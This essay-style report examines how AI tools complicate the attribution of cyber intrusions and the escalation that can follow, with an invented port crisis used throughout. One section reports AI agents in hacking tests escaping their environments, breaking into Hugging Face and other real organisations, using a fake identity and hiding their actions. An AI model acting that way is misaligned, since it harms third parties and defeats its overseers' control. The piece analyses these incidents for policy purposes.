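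AI may change how such mistakes happen in at least two other ways. An analyst who knew nothing about nuclear engineering once had to ask someone who did, and that person might have pointed out that the material on the manifest had a dozen ordinary uses. A chatbot lets the analyst skip that conversation. Chatbots also make different people more likely to make the same mistake. If analysts in Hawaii and Florida put the same manifest into the same model and get the same wrong answer, their reports will seem to confirm each other, much as the two command posts' screens did in June 1980.

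But the chatbot could also have helped if the analyst had asked it for every innocent explanation of the cargo and the evidence that would rule each one out. Some analysts no doubt ask such questions already. Their successes rarely become news, so a single leaked failure cannot show whether AI has made intelligence reports less accurate overall.

### How widely US forces use these tools

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for chatbots, had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million by mid-June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). It had almost 1.7 million in early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By late September, more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The growth is hard to measure exactly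 because Constantin's figures are for daily users and Graham's is for weekly users. But the department has about three million military and civilian staff, so roughly two-thirds may have used the portal that week. About half a million are "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

These figures show how many people use the portal but not what they use it for, and much of the work is probably routine. Google's Gemini was the main model at first. Grok and ChatGPT joined it on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The military's version of ChatGPT is for sensitive but unclassified information (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*).

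Chatbots on classified networks matter more for judging an intrusion because those networks hold the relevant intercepts. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from companies including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft on those networks. One stated aim is to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments" (quoted in Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

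Commanders also use Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, it grew out of a colonel's wish for a shared digital map of the battlefield with AI built in. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Maven made it possible to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One of them was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children.

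The Minab strike seems to have gone wrong for a different reason from the ship report. According to Keating, the likely cause was outdated data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share data. Better software might have connected the note to the target. Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. A similar check would be useful for intrusions, since in the port case the evidence linking the rented server to the neighbour's hackers was two years old.

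Oversight has not kept pace with the tools. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post, officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards.

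Political leaders can also bypass the analysts and ask a chatbot. The House letter cites press reports that Trump spent hours talking to Grok in December 2025 and asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture a few weeks later. After Venezuelan exiles in the United States celebrated, he reportedly concluded that Grok was "ingenious". Many people could have made the same prediction, and one success is little reason to trust a chatbot to judge what a foreign hacker intends.

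## Intrusions by AI agents that no state ordered

An AI system can itself be the intruder whose traces analysts have to interpret. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside networks during tests, although nobody had meant them to. The models were working as AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using websites themselves. Such incidents make it harder to work out who was behind an intrusion and what they intended, because few investigators would think of a test gone wrong.

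### What the victims knew

In mid-July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, detected an intruder in its network. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder had reached some internal data sets and taken credentials. Software based on a language model had distinguished the intrusion from routine activity, and further AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of days. The company could tell that an AI agent had carried out the intrusion but not whose agent it was. It named no suspect and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

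Hugging Face speculated that the model behind the agent might have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. Either way, somebody would have been using AI to attack the company. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, also treated the incident as an early example of defenders using AI against their adversaries' AI, and warned that state hackers and criminals were developing such tools.

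The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. They had escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. Attribution came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and twelve days after the agent's first recorded action on 9 July. It seems to have depended on OpenAI's own investigation, since nothing in the disclosure pointed to OpenAI.

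OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The test instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the models took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, the model broke into the systems of a security company that it hadn't set out to attack. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found them. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

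Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute soon disclosed similar incidents, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026). In one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used a fake identity and tried to hide what it had done. An investigator could easily mistake traces of such behavior for the work of a professional spy.

In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, as well as census data. OpenAI found no sign that they had reached private data or changed anything at the commission. Transluce, an AI research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also attempted a simple hack on an Education Department website. The attempt failed, and the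 department saw no effect on its website or databases. The published accounts don't mention any agency suspecting a foreign government. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the other activity it found, which was aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments, among others.

In August, Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, said in Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) that an incident like the Hugging Face break-in could begin in a federal network with an authorised security test that goes wrong. Paul Nakasone, who used to run the NSA and US Cyber Command and now sits on OpenAI's board, called the break-in "an inflection point". One security executive estimated a seven in ten chance of a comparable federal incident. What was disclosed in September was far less serious, since no agent is known to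 have got inside a federal network.

### More intruders, fewer clues

Criminals who deliberately use automated attack tools probably cause far more intrusions than runaway tests do. CISA issued an alert about these tools on 30 November 2026. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that, according to the alert, the tools let attackers work faster and reach more organisations but do not change their methods or the weaknesses they exploit.

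If the methods stay the same, they can't show whether a person or a program carried out an intrusion. Scale also becomes less informative. Break-ins at twenty water utilities in one weekend would once have suggested a large, organised team, and the Pentagon took the scale of the Solar Sunrise intrusions seriously for that sort of reason. One criminal with the right software might now be able to carry out that many break-ins. Persistence is a weaker sign too, because, as Nextgov/FCW notes, an agent may keep going long after a person would have questioned whether the target was worth the effort.

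More intrusions with no state purpose also lower the share of intrusions that are preparation for attack. In the earlier example, 5 of 1,000 intrusions were preparation for attack, and about 8% of the software's flags were correct. Adding 1,000 harmless intrusions, flagged at the same rate as the original harmless ones, would cut the share of correct flags to about 4%.

The effect is larger when the new intruders share the features that used to distinguish states. Suppose states carry out 100 of 1,000 intrusions, and 60% of theirs are highly skilled, compared with 3% of the rest. Automated tools and stray agents then add 900 more intrusions, 60% of them highly skilled.

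| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled intrusions by states | 60 | 60 |
| Skilled intrusions by others | 27 | 567 |
| Chance that a skilled intruder works for a state | 69% | 10% |

The likelihood ratio for skill falls from 20 to about 1.9. The figure of 900 is invented, and AI companies have disclosed only a handful of accidental break-ins. States will also use agents themselves. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes two operations reportedly carried out with AI agents: a spying campaign that Anthropic attributed to a China-linked group, and an attack on Taiwan with suspected Chinese links. It also says Anthropic was reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive work. If state intrusions also doubled in the example, the chance in the bottom row would be about 17%.

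An AI decision support program trained on intrusions from before 2026 might keep treating great speed and skill as signs of a state, because states carried out most of the earlier intrusions with those traits. No public case shows this happening.

The line between state and private intruders was already unclear. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that governments sometimes direct or protect criminal hackers. According to Just Security, a US presidential memorandum from the summer of 2026 directs officials to treat a foreign group that commits cybercrime against Americans as non-state unless the intelligence agencies can clearly show a link to a government. Private companies may then act against the group under federal supervision. This default reduces the risk of blaming a state for a private group's crime, but makes it easier for an American company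 to act against a foreign government's operators by mistake.

### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Uncertainty about who is responsible also affects whether states are willing to attack. Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky modeled this in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), with one defender and several potential attackers. An attacker that gets an opportunity knows what it would gain from attacking and weighs this against the risk of retaliation. The defender doesn't see who attacked, but receives a noisy signal that either points to one of the potential attackers or shows nothing. It wants to punish only the attacker responsible, and uses the signal to decide whether to retaliate and against whom.

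The signal can be wrong in three ways. It may show nothing after a real attack (a detection failure), point to one state when another attacked (misidentification), or point to a state when none attacked (a false alarm). If an AI agent's intrusion looks like a state's work, the signal that results is a false alarm in this sense, even though the intrusion was real.

The defender retaliates only if the accused is sufficiently likely to be guilty. That probability is

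T / (T + W + N)

where T is the probability that the neighbour attacked and the signal points to it, W the probability that another state attacked and the signal points to the neighbour anyway, and N the probability that no state attacked and the signal still points to the neighbour.

As an illustration, suppose that in a given year the neighbour attacks with a probability of 10% and a second rival with a probability of 5%. The signal points to the neighbour in 80% of the neighbour's attacks, in 20% of the rival's, and in 1% of years without any attack. An accusation against the neighbour is then right with a probability of

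0.080 / (0.080 + 0.010 + 0.0085) ≈ 81%

This is just enough for a government with the 80% threshold from the earlier example to retaliate. If stray agents raise the false alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the probability drops to about 60% and the government no longer retaliates. The neighbour now has less to fear and may attack more often. Even if it attacked twice as often, an accusation would be right only about 77% of the time.

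The second rival would benefit as well. When the neighbour becomes more aggressive, the defender has more reason to suspect it and less reason to suspect anyone else, so the others become more aggressive too. Baliga and his co-authors show that this process still settles at a single equilibrium.

Better detection can strengthen deterrence or weaken it. In the model, deterrence improves if the defender's system raises fewer false alarms, catches more attacks without making the culprits harder to identify, or shows nothing in cases where it would otherwise have named the wrong state. But finding more attacks of unclear origin can weaken deterrence, because they make every accusation less certain. Software that detected the kind of break-in that Anthropic's victims missed might have this effect, though it would still be worth having because the victims could then fix the vulnerability.

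Seeking too much certainty can also backfire. Suppose that a signal is right 85% of the time, so the defender always retaliates. A new analysis tool then sorts these signals into two equal groups, one right 98% of the time and the other 72%. The defender now retaliates only after signals in the first group. Out of 100 signals, it punishes one innocent state instead of fifteen, but it also punishes only 49 of the 85 guilty ones, and an attacker would notice that punishment had become less likely.

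The model assumes that the defender knows how often each kind of error occurs, but in 2026 no government could know how many stray agents were active. A government that underestimates the number will retaliate too often, while one that overestimates it, perhaps after a summer of news coverage, may dismiss a real attack as another runaway test. A state could exploit this by making its own intrusions look like runaway tests.

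### An agent in the port

In another version of the invented port case, an AI company in the neighbouring country is testing a model's hacking skills. The exercise targets a fictional port that happens to share the real port's name, and the company doesn't know the model has internet access. Over a weekend, the model breaks into the real port's systems, steals credentials and reaches the crane controls. The security agency finds the traces on Tuesday, a week into the dispute over the strait.

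The analysts correctly trace the intruder to the neighbouring country. They see thousands of actions in two days, which suggests a large team. The intruder took credentials and little else, as Volt Typhoon did, and targeted equipment that holds few secrets. These signs all come from a single test of an AI agent, though they seem to support one another. Schneier (2026) remarks in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that if the model had come from a Chinese company, "This would be an international crisis."

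The neighbour's government might not know about the test either. It would truthfully deny responsibility, but the port's government would expect the same denial after a real operation. In Baliga and his co-authors' model, a state is deterred to the extent that attacking would raise its risk of retaliation. If the port's government is likely to punish the neighbour for the agent's intrusion anyway, the neighbour gains less by holding back. The model deals with retaliation after an attack, whereas the minister has to decide before one, so it leaves out the fear of being struck first.

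A state's own agent could also exceed its orders. Just Security warns that operators who lost control of an agent could set off an escalation that leads to military confrontation. If the neighbour had sent an agent to copy cargo lists and it moved on to the crane controls by itself, the port's analysts would be right about who sent it but could still be wrong about what the neighbour intended.

### Why these cases may be easier to clear up

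An AI company usually has a record of what the intruder was told to do and what it did, which investigators of human hackers rarely get. Anthropic's transcripts also contain reasoning that its models wrote as they worked. One model wrote that a step it was considering would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Such reasoning may not fully explain a model's behaviour, but it is much better evidence of purpose than a login from a rented server.

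A company can also search these records quickly. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day, whereas the Solar Sunrise investigators needed more than three weeks and a series of court orders. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue agents, including reporting incidents. If companies follow these practices, a government that finds a strange intruder may be able to rule out the best-known AI laboratories within a day or two.

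This depends on someone searching the records. Anthropic's records had contained the evidence since April, but nobody searched them until another company's accident prompted it. Criminals who run a downloaded model on their own machines are unlikely to share any records. Even the Hugging Face case, which involved two cooperative companies in friendly countries, took more time than the port's minister would have.

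Records from a company in a rival state would also be hard to trust. The port's security agency could compare them with its own records, as Hugging Face did when it matched logs recovered from the agent against its platform's logs. Thousands of matching entries would be very hard to fake, so they would be good evidence that the company's agent was the intruder. They would not rule out government involvement, because an agent acting on the government's orders would leave the same entries. The instructions at the start of the test could settle that question, but they are only a few lines of text, and the company could have rewritten them afterwards.

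## Proposals to keep a misread intrusion from causing escalation

An AI company's records can help explain an intrusion once somebody asks for them. Officials and researchers have proposed other safeguards that would change how analysts write up an intrusion, what leaders may do about it, and what rival governments promise each other. Most of these proposals come from nuclear strategy or general rules on intelligence, and few were made with misread intrusions in mind.

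### Stating how uncertain a judgement is

American intelligence analysts have worked under a common set of standards since 2007. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It gives each expression of likelihood a range:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
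| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probably | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must not put one of these expressions in the same sentence as a confidence level such as "high confidence". They must also describe their sources and methods, distinguish evidence from assumptions, assess plausible rival explanations and, where appropriate, name the evidence that would change the judgement. Anyone following these rules in the case of the Chinese ship would have had to tell readers that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

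ICD 203 was still in force in 2026, and ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, the agencies' directive on AI, refers to it on analytic bias. McMahon (2024), writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, suggests that it may be time to re-examine ICD 203 now that analysts use AI tools. One useful addition would be a requirement to state the base rate, meaning how often similar intrusions have come before an attack. Without that requirement, an analyst can obey every rule in the directive and still leave a minister unaware that such intrusions almost never come before an attack.

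In practice the standards have worked less well than the table suggests. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, criticizes ICD 203 for never defining the confidence levels. Agencies use different criteria, most reports seem to default to "moderate", and senior readers have been confused about what the levels mean. The paper also doubts that likelihood and confidence can be fully separated, since an analyst with poor evidence should not call an invasion "almost certain". A former analyst writes in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the framework.

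### Software that shows its alternatives

A program that flags intrusions could follow similar rules. For the port, it might report that 5 in 1,000 comparable intrusions came before an attack and that criminals also rent the server the intruders used. It could add that destructive code on the crane controllers would raise its estimate and a ransom demand would lower it. No agency appears to have publicly described software that does all of this.

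Listing rival explanations can also backfire. Pfaff warns that generative models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. A minister who reads six fluent explanations, one of them an imminent attack, may treat them as equally likely. That would put the chance of an attack at about 17%, when the base rate was 0.5%. The program should therefore give the explanations probabilities that add up to 100%.

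One way to calculate these probabilities is with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node affects the probability of another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks because they can combine different kinds of evidence, show the uncertainty and update every estimate when new information arrives.

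A small network for the port might have three nodes: the crisis, a plan to attack and the login. Arrows run from the crisis to the other two nodes, and from the plan to the login. The probability of all three together is

P(crisis) × P(plan | crisis) × P(login | plan, crisis)

where the bar means "given". Suppose the figures from the earlier command-network example apply here: a 5% chance of a plan to attack, and a 90% chance of finding the neighbour in the network if it has a plan or 60% if it does not. The login then raises the chance of a plan to about 7%. An analyst who forgot that worried states spy more, and used a peacetime figure of 20% instead of 60%, would get 19%. Drawing the network does not prevent this mistake, but it forces the analyst to write the 20% down, where a colleague can question it.

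Jackson and colleagues designed their approach for a different purpose, deciding when an AI model poses too much cyber risk, and they illustrate it with phishing. They acknowledge that data are scarce, so experts would have to estimate many of the probabilities, and that such a network is hard to validate. Both problems would be worse for intrusions that precede attacks. Putting guesses into a network may also make them look more scientific than they would in a paragraph that labels them as guesses.

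### Leaving intent to people

In *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a policy brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Hoffman and Kim (2023) recommend that commanders use AI only for narrow questions that suit it and leave problems such as an adversary's intent to human judgement. They also want systems to report how confident they are and detect tampering, and senior decision-makers to help test the systems they will rely on. A minister who had seen a program raise mostly false alarms in testing would probably be more cautious about its later warnings.

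The brief also describes a danger that better accuracy would not remove. If leaders discover that someone has compromised an AI system they depend on, they may doubt that their forces will work or survive, and escalate deliberately if a conflict already seems close.

These proposals are still only recommendations. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks courses of action. It is also hard to separate narrow questions from questions about intent. The analyst who wrote the ship report apparently used the chatbot for the narrow task of identifying some cargo, but that identification largely determined what readers would think the ship was doing. People are not reliably better than AI at judging intent, either. The KGB officers who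 ran RYAN and the American analysts who dismissed Soviet fears in 1984 both misjudged the other side, and the best forecasting bots now roughly match professional forecasters. Hoffman and Kim's advice still seems sensible for intrusions because nobody has tested AI on judging the intent behind them, but good test results would be a reason to revise it.

In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) focus on the commander. They propose that officers record the reasoning behind their decisions, that colleagues routinely challenge it, and that headquarters remain able to work without the software. Written reasons would at least show whether a commander had any grounds for a decision beyond the software's recommendation. But they take time to write, and a tired officer can ask a chatbot to do it.

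### A second source before any use of force

Missile-warning specialists use the term "dual phenomenology" for the practice of checking satellites against radars. A government could adopt a similar rule for intrusions and take no forceful action until evidence from outside the network, such as an intercepted order or troop movements, also pointed to an attack. No government has publicly committed to this.

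How strong the second piece of evidence needs to be depends on the first. With the losses assumed earlier, retaliation made sense only above a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Dividing 4 by the odds after the first flag gives the likelihood ratio that the second source must supply:

| When the software raises the flag | Chance that the flag is right | Likelihood ratio needed from a second source |
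|---|---|---|
| Quiet week | 8% | 44 |
| Crisis, allowing for extra spying | 23% | 13 |
| Crisis, ignoring extra spying | 67% | 2 |

An analyst who overlooks the extra spying will accept a second source that is less than a sixth as strong as it needs to be. Almost any rumour of troop movements might have a likelihood ratio of 2, so the rule has to specify the quality of the evidence as well as the number of sources. The sources also have to be independent, and they aren't if the same chatbot interpreted both.

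The rule would sometimes make a government wait while a real attack was coming. If only 60% of planned attacks left any trace outside the network, the rule would block a justified early response to the other 40%. An adversary who knew about the rule would also try harder to hide troop movements and orders. This risk is tolerable for a port, because the government can disconnect the cranes without a second source and can retaliate afterwards if the attack happens. It is harder to accept for a missile command whose leaders fear they could not respond after an attack.

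### Limits on automatic response

A human cannot apply any of these safeguards if software responds first. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked NSA documents, told James Bamford of *Wired* about an NSA programme called MonsterMind. He said it would scan internet traffic for the start of a foreign cyber attack and block it, and that it could also strike back without anyone's approval. Snowden pointed out that attackers often route their traffic through other countries, so the programme might hit an innocent third party. The Emirati provider in Solar Sunrise was one such third party. The US government has not publicly confirmed the programme, and it is unclear whether it ever operated as he described.

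Tianjiao Jiang, a security scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns that one country's defensive AI might react automatically to suspicious activity, and another country's AI might mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

Software should follow different rules for blocking traffic and for counter-attacking. It needs to block some attacks within seconds, particularly now that AI tools let attackers work faster, and a mistaken block rarely does much harm. If the software has already cut the connection, a counter-attack does not stop the intrusion any sooner. A ban on automatic counter-attacks would therefore weaken defence only slightly, except where the only way to stop an attack is to disable the machines it comes from.

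### What the Biden–Xi statement leaves out

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes the agreement as covering the authorisation and execution of a launch. But leaders have to judge whether an attack is coming before they decide on either. In terms of the earlier formula for when to act, the agreement requires a human to compare p with the threshold but allows software to supply p.

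In 1983, Petrov's job was to judge a warning, and he had no authority to launch anything. If the Soviet Union had replaced him with a program that confirmed every satellite alarm, but had left the launch decision to the country's leaders, the arrangement would have complied fully with the 2024 statement. Keating makes a similar argument using the case of the Chinese ship, in which people were in charge of the operation throughout but relied on a false report.

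The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* explains that in nuclear command, "human in the loop" historically included having a person verify and analyse what the warning systems reported. Governments could write that wider meaning into a new statement. The person checking would still need time and access to evidence that had not passed through the same software. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that simply placing a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

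Researchers in both countries want to build on the statement. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a proposal to extend the principle to other strategic systems, although it considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. The American think tank CNAS (2026) wants specialists from the two governments to work out what human control means in nuclear operations. By late 2026 neither government had announced that it would apply the principle to warning or intelligence.

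### Promises between rivals

Acton proposes that states refrain from spying on nuclear command networks, first on their own and later through shared norms. This would remove the kind of intrusion most likely to cause a nuclear crisis. States would also give up valuable intelligence, including evidence that the other side is *not* preparing to launch. Many of these networks also carry conventional military traffic, so a state that promised to stay out would lose targets it might want in a conventional war. A 2021 joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies raised the problem, but US-China policy never reflected the study's points, according to Jiang (2026).

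Governments have found it easier to agree on communication channels. In June 2013 the United States and Russia set up a direct voice line between the White House's cyber coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council. They also agreed to send messages about cyber incidents through the centres they already used for notices of missile launches. Press reports say the Obama administration used the message link in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, a Russian official said Washington had closed the two countries' channel on cyber security. It is unclear whether anyone would answer the voice line in a crisis now.

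*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in September 2026, set out proposals by Jiang and by Brookings' Melanie Sisson. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) summarises them. Sisson wants only humans to be able to initiate AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines against AI that attacks nuclear command systems autonomously or decides by itself to use nuclear weapons, with further protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

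Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. They would help most when an AI agent exceeds its orders, and would do less about ordinary spying. A human operator who broke into a command network to copy files would violate neither Sisson's rule nor Jiang's ban on autonomous attacks, but the victim could misread the intrusion as preparation for attack. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* is more cautious than Sisson and Jiang. It argues that the two governments can't reasonably be expected to agree soon on red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, and recommends regular contact between their technical experts instead.

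In September 2026, the US and China discussed AI for the first time within their regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a further dialogue by November and a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence". As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, there was no public sign that the November talks had taken place.

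A channel also works only if the other side answers. Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

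### Why nobody can check

Inspectors can count missile silos, and satellites can photograph them. A government that wants to know whether its rival is keeping out of its command network can only search for intruders and hope that it would find them. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival is cheating, and that it would detect a cheat 20% of the time in any year. After a year in which it finds nothing, the probability of cheating is

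0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

Even after five such years it is still about 25%. Volt Typhoon's hackers stayed in some networks for at least that long.

Promises about human control are even harder to check. An attack looks the same from outside whether an officer or a program started it, and an officer who approves everything within two seconds may count as human control under a loose definition. To verify such a promise, a government would have to inspect its rival's most secret software or break into it, and breaking in is the kind of intrusion the promises are meant to prevent. Lonergan therefore treats the American and Chinese arrangements as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidents) rather than arms control.

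If states promised to stay out of each other's command networks and mostly kept that promise, an intrusion would also become stronger evidence of a coming attack. In the command-network example, finding an intruder raised the estimated chance of an attack only from 5% to about 7%, because a rival with no plan to attack would be there 60% of the time. If the promise cut that 60% to 5%, defenders would find intruders far less often, but each discovery would raise the estimate from 5% to about 49%. That increase is reasonable if the intruder works for the rival, but if it is a criminal or a stray AI agent, the promise has made the misreading much more dangerous. States that make this promise therefore need a working hotline more than states without such an agreement.

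### Back to the port

Suppose the minister in the port case orders an attack on the neighbour's networks on Friday, but the neighbour had only been watching military cargo. ICD 203's probability scale might have prevented this, because "probably" on that scale means at most 80%, which does not exceed the threshold for retaliation. But whoever shortened the analysts' report to one line dropped "probably", so the minister's office would also need to follow the scale.

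A base rate would have corrected the analysts' judgement itself. If 4 of 200 comparable intrusions in past crises had come before an attack, the starting odds of an attack would be 4 to 196. Even if intruders preparing an attack were five times as likely as others to target the crane controls, the probability of an attack would be only about 9%. By the earlier formula, that is high enough to justify disconnecting the crane network, but it is far too low to justify launching an attack.

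Requiring a second source is probably the most useful of the proposals for the port, because it would have stopped the minister even if the analysts had kept their mistaken view. The login, the server and the crane controls were all evidence of one break-in, and the agency had no separate evidence such as an intercepted order or a troop movement. A ban on automatic counter-attacks would have made no difference on Friday, because a person gave the order, but without such a ban a program might have struck the rented server on Tuesday night.

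Neither the Biden–Xi principle nor a ban on entering nuclear command networks would have applied. Sisson's rule covers important infrastructure, which might include the port, but it does not cover human spies who never start an attack. A hotline would have let the minister ask the neighbour about the login, but the neighbour would have denied everything whether or not it was planning to stop the cranes.

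The hotline would have been more useful if the intruder had been the AI company's runaway test. If someone in the neighbouring capital had answered a call on Wednesday, the government there might have asked its AI companies to search their records. Anthropic needed only about a day to find its own incidents, so the port's agency might have had thousands of log entries to compare with its own by Friday morning.
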